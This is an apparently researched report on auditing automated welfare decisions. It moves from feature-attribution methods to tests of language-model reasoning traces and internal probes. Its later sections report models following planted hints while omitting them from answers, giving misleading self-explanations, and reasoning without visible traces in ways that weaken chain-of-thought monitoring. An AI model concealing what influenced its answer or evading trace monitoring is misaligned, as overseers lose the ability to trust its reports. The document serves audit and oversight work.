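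To study models more typical than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five standard tables of data and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but not on the images. These results are strong evidence against relying on SHAP to answer these questions about a neural network, but weaker evidence about its use on a small decision tree.

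Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on its measure of survival. An auditor of the benefits office would make the same mistake by concluding from a zero share that the language of the form had no influence. The auditor can check for that influence directly with a paired test.

Direct testing requires running the model many times. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in 10 features can move the output by more than 1%. By one estimate, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a trivial amount of computing for a 30-feature risk model, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together.

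### What the auditor has to know already

In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Günther's group ask when an explanation reveals anything beyond the decision itself. Starting from every model the recipient considers possible, they first discard those that would have given this person a different result, then those that would have produced a different explanation. If the remaining models can still produce every pattern of results for other people that was possible before the second step, the explanation is uninformative.

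By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A tree sorts people by a series of questions, and a deep enough tree can match any explanation in a tiny region of the data while classifying everyone else in any way. Anchors have the same defect unless their precision is 100%. More explanations do not help, because the tree can match each one in a separate region. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP and anchors both become informative.

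Günther and colleagues count only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, which is a strict standard. Their proofs allow for models more contrived than one trained on real applications is likely to be, and they leave arguments from probability to later work. Still, their result gives an auditor a practical reason to ask about the model's structure. If the supplier states that the risk model is a single tree with at most six levels, and the auditor can confirm this by inspecting it, the same SHAP figures become better evidence.

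### Explanations from a party with something to lose

A developer who uses SHAP to find a bug wants the most useful explanation, but an agency that expects a legal challenge may want the one that is hardest to challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that requiring the agency to give the correct explanation cannot resolve this conflict of interest, because a complicated model has no unique correct explanation. How much each feature contributed depends on the assumptions of the method used, and the agency chooses among many reasonable sets of assumptions.

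Their experiments show how widely explanations of the same decision can vary. Four explanation methods, applied to the same model's prediction about one person's income, differed on which feature mattered most. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two models of diabetes data made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient for whom both predictions were the same.

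SHAP's result also depends on which reference group the agency chooses. Suppose an applicant pays €1,150 in rent, and the office's score rises by 0.0004 for every euro of rent, whatever the other features are. SHAP then gives rent a share of 0.0004 × (1,150 − the reference group's average rent). Against the district average of €780, the share is about 0.15, which may be the largest of any feature. If the office uses only previously investigated applicants, and their average rent is also €1,150, the share is zero. An agency can manipulate explanations deliberately, but it can also change this one by choosing between defensible reference groups.

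An auditor can still test whether an explanation is true. Running the model once with the changed inputs shows whether a counterfactual is true, and a SHAP figure is right or wrong once the office has named the reference group. But many true statements can explain the same decision, and no single one is the right choice for *the* reason. An auditor can narrow the office's choice by having it fix the method, settings and reference group in writing before it scores anyone, and a cryptographic proof can show that it kept to them. The office would then be choosing without knowing which applicants its choice would affect.

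Bordt and colleagues go further, concluding that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the agency's explanations and test the model itself. Recent evidence suggests that such testing can be quick. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined 32 medical models, 24 of them with planted flaws, and took a median of 16 minutes for each. It used the answers to its queries to write simplified copies, which reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the originals' outputs. Access to the weights hardly improved the copies of two neural networks (95.1% with the weights, 94.7% without). A copy that fits this well on average could still be wrong about a small group of patients.

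A public auditor cannot ignore explanations, because the law may require them to be true. The auditor can check them by querying the model. For each of the office's 4,000 letters, the auditor could replace the value of the feature named as the main reason with a typical value and rerun the model. If the score drops below the cut-off in 2,600 cases, the auditor can change features in pairs in the other 1,400 to see whether another feature was masking the named one's effect.

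### Checking explanations without the model

Applicants who pool their letters, or a charity that pools them, cannot rerun the model. They have only a collection of cases, each with its data, result and explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such an outsider needs to audit the explanations. They treat an explanation of the result for a person *x* as a *local region* *Rₓ* of people similar to *x*, paired with a simple rule *gₓ* that should match the model *f* within that region. Anchors fit this description directly, and LIME fits it with a weighted sum as the rule.

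The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong result:

*L*(*x*) = Pr[ *gₓ*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *Rₓ* ].

Suppose 800 of the office's 40,000 applicants have an income below €1,500 and a rent above €1,000. The anchor predicts an investigation for all 800. If the model selected 760 of them, the local loss is 5%.

To judge the system as a whole, the auditor sets a limit, γ, on acceptable local loss. The *explainability loss* is the share of all people whose explanation has a local loss of γ or more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to a simple average because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones. The *locality* λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. The region in the example covers 2% of applicants, so λ is at most 0.02.

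The lower bound concerns an auditor who wants to estimate the explainability loss with small tolerances: ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the estimate itself. Let ε be the larger of the two. Whatever method the auditor uses, some model and some set of explanations will produce a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

*c*₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the number needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ.

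The upper bound shows that enough data does solve the problem. The auditor splits the cases in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Apart from constants and logarithms, this takes

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. Suppose every region covers at least 2% of applicants and γ is 20%. The auditor is content to distinguish explanations that fail for more than 30% of their region from those that fail for less than 10% (ε₁ = 0.5), and wants the final share to within two percentage points (ε₂ = 0.02). The formula then gives 7,500, which suggests that the task is feasible for an office with 40,000 cases a year.

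The region an explanation covers shrinks very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose an explanation applies to half the range of each of the office's 30 features, and that the features are independent and uniformly distributed. The region then covers (1/2)³⁰ of the population, or about one applicant in a billion. A year's 40,000 cases will almost certainly include nobody else in that region, so an auditor cannot use them to check the explanation. Even if the office explained all 40,000 results this way, an applicant would fall inside somebody else's region only once or twice.

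Real features overlap, so the region covers more applicants and the explanation is easier to check. If the 30 features carried only as much independent information as eight, the region would cover one applicant in 256, or about 156 people. An anchor that restricts only three independent features to half their range covers an eighth of all applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features, and an office that wants outsiders to check its explanations should keep them short.

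A short explanation may be inaccurate or apply to very few people. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation that applies a weighted sum within a ball-shaped region either fails for at least a sixth of that region or covers no more than 3^(1 − *d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one person in 69 trillion.

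These results assume that the auditor receives random cases and cannot choose them, and that the population varies continuously in at least one respect, such as exact income. The lower bound concerns the worst model and explanations, so a particular office's explanations may be easier to check. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation does not specify a region or a rule that an auditor could test. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

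An auditor who can run the model is in a much better position, because they can quickly invent 1,000 applicants inside the region. But local loss is measured over real people, who may differ from the invented ones. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem of estimating the average result in each person's neighbourhood, which includes checking anchors. It proves that sometimes no fixed number of cases is enough to learn these averages, even if the auditor knows the model completely, because the averages also depend on how people are distributed. The problem is hard when there are many small, separate neighbourhoods. The benefits auditor can therefore use invented cases to find exceptions to a rule, but needs real applications to estimate how many people the exceptions affect.

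### What an honest explanation is worth

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports a more encouraging result, that explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to check whether a model's result ever depends on a particular feature. The auditor knows the type of model, chooses which cases to submit, and receives a truthful explanation with each answer. Without explanations, the obvious method is to run random paired tests until one shows a difference. How many queries explanations save depends on their type.

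| Model | Explanation | Queries needed at worst | Results of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | None (random paired tests) | Depends on how rare the effect is | 9 to 905 on average |
| Weighted sum | Closest counterfactual | 1 | Not tested |
| Weighted sum | Anchor | About as many as without explanations | Less than half as many on one income dataset |
| Decision tree | The path of questions that led to the result | Proportional to the number of questions and outcomes in the tree | 2 to 54 on average |

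A single counterfactual is enough because the shortest way to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it. If the model computes *w*·*x* + *b* and decides by whether the result is above zero, the closest point on the boundary is

*x* − [ (*w*·*x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖² ] × *w*.

The change is a multiple of the weights *w*, so it affects only features with nonzero weights. The auditor can therefore see from one explanation which features the model uses.

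Anchors may add nothing, because a truthful anchor may cover only people whose results the auditor could already have inferred. Typical anchors are more useful, and paths through decision trees did better still. In one credit dataset, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random tests.

This is compatible with the result of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg because the two papers make different assumptions about the auditor. In *XAudit*, the auditor trusts the explanations and uses them to learn about the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, the auditor does not trust the explanations and must check whether they are accurate, without being able to choose the cases or knowing what type of model is being explained.

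The single-query result holds only if all its conditions do. If the model is a weighted sum but the software returns a weak counterfactual, the counterfactual might change both the rent and the language of the form even though language has no weight, which would give a false alarm. It might also change only the rent even though language does have a weight, and the auditor would miss the effect. Günther and colleagues prove that a strong counterfactual is still informative for more complex models, because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must receive the same result as the applicant. A weak counterfactual shows only the result for one invented person.

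Yadav and colleagues also consider dishonest providers. Querying alone cannot catch a provider that answers every query from a different model. If the results are genuine but the explanations may be false, they recommend auditing without anchors, because checking an anchor takes more work than it saves. By their formula, confirming an anchor's precision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 cases. Random paired tests need only about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a feature that changes 1% of results.

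The benefits auditor can run the explanation software on the stored risk model instead of trusting the office's output. If SHAP or LIME attributes an unexpectedly large share of the risk score to the language of the form, the auditor has a reason to start the paired tests with that input.

### From a true explanation to a wrong decision

Even a faithful explanation may not help an applicant overturn a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo's argument that most people lack the statistical literacy and expert knowledge to interpret these explanations correctly. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the problem goes beyond comprehension. They give the example of a person whose LIME explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved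 the chance of approval. This is so odd that the model is probably wrong about some cases close to this person's, but that does not show the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an agency's own standards, make it reverse a decision. The first is conflicting results from equally good models. If the supplier could have trained 20 versions of the risk model with the same accuracy, and 12 of them would not have selected the applicant, the selection depended on an arbitrary choice between versions. An auditor can test for this only if the supplier trains the alternatives or provides the data for someone else to do so.

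Another ground is a wrong input that changed the result, such as a weekly rent recorded as a monthly one. The stored log entry makes this easy to check.

The third kind is evidence the model has no input for. Suppose the applicant's brother pays €500 of the rent, and the risk model has no feature for help from relatives. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can only describe the model's 30 features, so none of them would reveal the omission. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to evidence of these kinds. To check whether the office respects those rights, the auditor would have to look for cases in which an applicant reported such a fact, and find out whether the official who signed the letter had the authority to act on it and did.

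## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its answer

LIME and SHAP describe a model from the outside, but a language model can also explain its own output in words, as ChatGPT did in its comments on the humanities grants. These self-explanations are easy to read but hard to check, because a sentence such as "the rent is high for this income" states no method and gives no figure that an auditor could recompute. The auditor has to run experiments to find out whether the stated reason led to the output.

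### The trace, the summary and the letter

Many language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can affect the answer as well as describe how the model reached it. Users often see only the provider's summary of the trace and the answer, with any explanation it contains.

Suppose the benefits office's language model writes in its trace, "Selected for investigation, no reason given. Rent looks high for this income, so use that." The summary might be "Considered the applicant's housing costs", and the letter then gives a mismatch between income and rent as the reason for the investigation. The trace would have shown an auditor that the model guessed the reason, but the summary leaves that out and the letter states the guess as fact.

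Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons AI developers withhold raw traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. Even a raw trace may need interpreting. When OpenAI published excerpts from the traces of some misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

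### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation mentions something that influenced its answer. The researcher asks the model a question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these shifted models' answers but were not mentioned in the written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1.

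Newer results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six types of hint. One type rearranged the options so that the wrong answer always came first, and the other five were text. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

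The rates also depended on the hint and on who judged the traces.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to a single AI judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data marked this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
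| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining traces to the three judges. This difference probably explains the large gap between the two methods' results for the professor hint. In a trace, the model can mention the professor's opinion, say it will solve the problem independently, and then give the professor's answer. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence might not.

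The choice of method matters to an auditor comparing products. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young checked the two methods against each other but not against human labels, so neither method's rates can be taken as the true ones. An auditor should decide before the test whether a mention is enough, and should personally read a sample of the traces.

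DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. The increase does not show that the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Another weakness of the test is that some switches would have happened without the hint. Young ran each question without a hint only once, at temperature zero, where rounding can still change the answer. If the hint did not cause a switch, a trace that does not mention it has left nothing out. An auditor can estimate how often answers change without a hint by running the unhinted question several times.

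The kind of hint may matter even more. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In a government office, most of what influences a model is meant to help, such as official guidance or a caseworker's notes. A test that uses only misleading hints could therefore overstate how often the model acknowledges its influences in ordinary work.

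### From the trace to the answer

A hint that appears in the trace may still be missing from the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint to a wrong answer, and searched the trace and final answer separately for words linked to that hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

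The share of cases in which the hint showed only in the trace also differed greatly between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of its answers in those cases contained a relevant word, although 93% of its traces did.

These figures probably overstate how much the models leave out when someone asks for their reasons. The prompt told them only to select one answer, so a single-letter reply would count as an omission. The search terms also included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear by accident in a trace thousands of words long, but the search would miss paraphrases. Even so, the final answers clearly mention influences less often than the traces do, and an auditor who reads only the answers should not treat the omission of an influence as evidence that it was absent.

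### Predicting the next case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models stop following the hints. Young's models still followed them in 20% to 45% of runs, so the objection is premature for open-weight models. Mayne and colleagues base their own test on the idea that if an explanation truly describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases.

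The test has five steps.

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. One question describes an employee's age, salary, overtime and so on, and asks whether this person will soon leave the company.
2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
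4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

The denominator is the share of predictions that were initially wrong, so the gain is the net proportion of those errors that the explanations removed. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. A smaller rise, from 90% to 95%, gives a larger gain of one half because it removes half the errors. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, zero means they did not help, and a negative number means they made the predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when *a*₀ is very high. If *a*₀ is 98%, a change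 of one percentage point in accuracy changes the gain by 0.5.

Paired tests can produce descriptions of people who could not exist. Taking the new cases from real data avoids this common problem. Letting two features differ also tests whether an explanation shows how features work together.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The result was similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

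Even the best models' explanations therefore left about two thirds of the errors in place. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is partly unpredictable. But chance accounted for less than half of the shortfall for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, since a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

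The gain also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help at all. An agency should test its own type of case instead of relying on a model's average, especially if the decisions involve moral judgement.

### How much a model knows about itself

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if the model that wrote it had no information about how the answer came about. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

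| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The models' own explanations did better in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks. Gemma 3 models do not write reasoning traces, so access to a private trace cannot explain their advantage.

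The advantage is real but small, since the outside explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Another language model could therefore work out most of the useful information in the explanations from the question and the answer. An auditor who finds that an explanation predicts a model's behaviour well has not shown that the explanation came from inside knowledge.

### The pedestrians

All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. The rate was highest for very small models and about 6% to 9% for the commercial ones.

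In one of their examples, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. The reason it gave was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The same principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

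The first explanation is clear, consistent with the choice and morally respectable, and nobody could have found a fault just by reading it. The fault appeared only when someone used its principle to predict the model's choice in a second case and then tested that case.

There is only weak evidence that models generally conceal the influence of sex or race in this way. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, which are relevant to income, but not when the second person differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words. That may be right on average, but an equality regulator would still have to take the pedestrian example seriously, because even one misleading explanation can hide an unlawful ground for a decision.

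### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a language model decides which applications need a closer look. If a file contains a caseworker's note, as only 5% do, the model follows the note. Otherwise, it selects applicants whose rent exceeds 70% of their income. Its explanations always cite rent and income.

These explanations would do well on the prediction test, because they describe how the model treats 95% of applicants. They would fail a hint test, because they never mention the auditor's planted note when it changes the result. Both findings are correct, because the prediction test measures how much the explanations reveal about ordinary cases on average, while the hint test checks whether they mention one particular cause when it changed the result.

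Conversely, a model could pass the hint test even if its explanations don't help anyone predict its next decision. It might mention every planted note but otherwise offer only vague phrases such as "taking all the circumstances into account".

Even a false explanation can help a reader predict a model's decisions. If large households in a city usually pay high rents, a reader who is told that the model selects people for high rent will predict its decisions fairly accurately even if it selects them for household size. Small households with high rents and large households with low rents would expose the error, but if they are rare in the data, the prediction test will include few of them.

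### What the tests can show about the letter

Both tests were designed for a model that explains its own answer. ChatGPT explained its own answers about the humanities grants, so an auditor could have applied either test directly. The benefits office's language model explains a decision that the risk model made, so its letters resemble the outside explanations in Mayne's experiment. Even a perfect trace would show only how the language model chose a reason for the letter, not why the risk model selected the applicant.

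The prediction test still works on the letters if the auditor asks readers to predict the risk model's decisions. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 pairs of similar applications from the files. The first applicant in each pair received a letter, and half of the second applicants were investigated. Without this balance, a reader could be right 90% of the time by always predicting no investigation. Without the letter, readers correctly predict the decisions for 700 of the second applicants. With it, they correct 80 wrong predictions but change 50 right ones to wrong, for a total of 730. The gain is 0.03/0.30, or 10% of the possible improvement.

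A split as uneven as 80 to 50 would occur by chance in only about one audit in a hundred, so the auditor can report that the letters contain some information about whom the risk model selects. But a good guess from the application form could have produced the same gain. To check, the auditor can have an unrelated language model write letters from the same forms and repeat the test. If those letters also produce a 10% gain, the office's letters are no better than guesses from the form. If the office then adds SHAP's largest contributions to the prompt and the gain rises to 25%, the auditor has measured how much that change helped.

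The gain is an average, so an individual applicant can't use any of this to tell whether their letter is true. The auditor can check that only by changing the rent in the applicant's own record and rerunning the risk model.

The auditor can use the hint test to find out what else can influence the letter. Suppose the auditor takes 500 stored prompts whose letters gave a reason other than rent, and adds to each a caseworker's remark that the rent looks suspicious. The model gives rent as the reason in 120 of the new letters. When the auditor reruns the same prompts without the remark, 20 letters switch to rent by chance, so the remark probably caused about 100 of the 120 switches. In the 120 cases that switched with the remark, 80 traces and 10 letters mention it.

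The auditor can then report that a caseworker's suspicion can change the reason an applicant receives, and that the letters seldom disclose it. Chance probably explains at most about 20 of the 40 switches whose traces don't mention the remark, so reading the traces would miss some real influences too. The auditor cannot conclude that caseworkers' remarks affected any letters the office actually sent, but could check whether the stored prompts contained such remarks.

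Even if all 120 letters had mentioned the remark, the finding would apply only to remarks of that kind. Young's results varied so much between types of hint that passing a test with one type is weak evidence that the model would pass with another.

### Whether the model needed the trace

A trace is strongest as evidence when the model needed it to reach its answer, because the necessary steps then have to pass through the written text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when models need the trace. They cut traces off at various points and made the model answer immediately. A separate model read the same unfinished traces and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. The researchers also trained a probe to read the answer from the first model's internal activity.

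On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B could often give their final answer almost from the start, but the reader could not identify it from the trace until much later. The models kept writing what looked like deliberation after their answer was settled. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers were little better than guesses at first and improved as the trace went on. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers improved at nearly the same rate as the reader's, but GPT-OSS-120B's were noticeably ahead of the reader's even on these harder questions. Difficulty alone therefore does not guarantee that a trace reveals the answer as soon as the model can give it.

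Early certainty means that the trace is not a record of how the model reached its answer. The stated reasons may still be true, since a person can also know an answer at once and justify it accurately afterwards. The hint tests and these results concern only one way a trace can mislead. Davies and Bearman list two others, and no single test covers all three. The model may need to write the text to compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, which can be revealed by deleting or altering parts of the trace. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see, which can be revealed by rewording the trace without changing its meaning.

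Models are quickly becoming able to solve a wider range of problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 UK AISI reported how hard a mathematics problem models could solve this way. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

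OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain changes of architecture, are also better at reasoning without writing out a trace. The researchers expect monitoring models through their traces to become harder as the models become more capable.

This changes little for the benefits letter, because an official can pick an odd-looking fact from a short form in a minute or two, and even an older model could probably do it without a reasoning trace. The auditor can check by cutting the trace off after its first tenth and asking the model for the letter. If 95 of 100 letters give the same reason as before, the rest of the trace did not determine that reason.

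The finding matters more for longer work, such as assessing a disability claim from a file of medical reports. An auditor could once argue that a model must have written down the main steps of a long assessment because it could not have completed the assessment otherwise. Although times measured on competition mathematics do not translate directly to casework, that argument is weaker for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, and the auditor now has to test it for each model and task.

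Auditors can therefore no longer infer much from what a trace omits. If the trace for a disability claim never mentions the applicant's nationality, the model may still have taken it into account, and only a paired test can show whether it did. If the trace cites nationality as grounds for doubt, the auditor still has a strong reason to investigate, even though the model might have reached the same result without considering it.

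### What developers disclose about traces

Developers have acknowledged some of this decline. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it considers the traces legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its tests for unfaithful reasoning show some improvement as models become more capable.

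Such statements rest mostly on the companies' private tests, and the companies define and measure faithfulness differently, so an agency cannot use them to decide whose traces to trust. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and found that all three report only partially on how faithful their traces are and on outsiders' access to them. None publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

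The comparison also shows that access to raw traces is negotiable. Several developers have shared them with METR under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may grant access where a specific check requires it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to qualified outsiders, including governments. A public auditor could reasonably count as one of these outsiders. An agency has the most power to negotiate access before it signs the contract.

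The benefits office stores the exact weights of the model it runs, so it can add the raw trace to each applicant's log entry without a provider's permission. If it moved to a hosted model that returned only summaries of the trace, an auditor could still run both tests on the finished letters, but could no longer find out that a trace had contained the words "no reason given".

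## Checking stated reasons against the model's internals

The benefits office runs its own copy of the language model that drafts its letters, so an auditor can read the traces and also record and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. This is the white-box access that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have. A probe can show that the activations contain particular information, and an intervention can show that this information affects the output. A traced circuit is a hypothesis about how the model uses it.

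Like the trace, these methods can show only how the language model chose the reason in the letter, not why the risk model selected the applicant.

### Finding information with a probe

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer revises them. A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains to read one fact from the activations. A common kind uses the same formula as Allegheny County's risk score, with activations in place of family records. Its learned weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the higher the estimated probability that the fact holds.

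Probes are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the office never gives the language model an applicant's risk score, but the auditor trains a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the score was above 0.90, and the probe is right 75% of the time. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had the score. High scorers tend to have high rents and low incomes, and both are on the application form given to the model, so a classifier trained on the form alone might also be right 75% of the time.

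*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with real models. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers fed its analyses back to it, recorded its activations as it processed them, and trained probes on those activations to tell whether each text identified a flaw, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the ranking measure used for the Allegheny tool, where guessing scores 50%, the probes scored between 84% and 98%.

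Classifiers that saw only the words did about as well as the probes, and the probes' advantage was no greater on the model's own analyses than on another model's. The probes' high scores therefore show that the activations represented the text the model was reading, but not that the model used the steps in that text to reach its verdict. An auditor who reports a probe's accuracy should also report a text classifier's for comparison.

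### Changing the activations

A researcher can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model and watching the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They then suppressed the activity that represented Texas and added activity that represented California, which they had identified from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce that particular city.

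A researcher can also remove information. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *u* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average of *h*·*u* over other cases, then

*h*′ = *h* + (*m* − *h*·*u*) × *u*

sets the activations to their average along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues did this with the direction for identifying a flaw, and the model's verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases. Since any disturbance can change some answers, they repeated the experiment with five random directions, which changed between 5 and 11 verdicts each.

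That difference is weak evidence. Even if the probe's direction mattered no more than a random one, it would have about a one-in-six chance of changing the most verdicts of the six directions. The researchers' test gave a *p*-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They could also read a verdict both before and after the intervention in only 36 of the 59 cases, so the true number of changes could be anywhere from 15 to 38. A second measure gave slightly stronger evidence. Of 27 analyses that had identified a flaw, 13 no longer did so after the intervention (*p* = 0.034, uncorrected for multiple tests). Li and colleagues call this causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but acknowledge that it does not show that the direction controls only the step it is named after.

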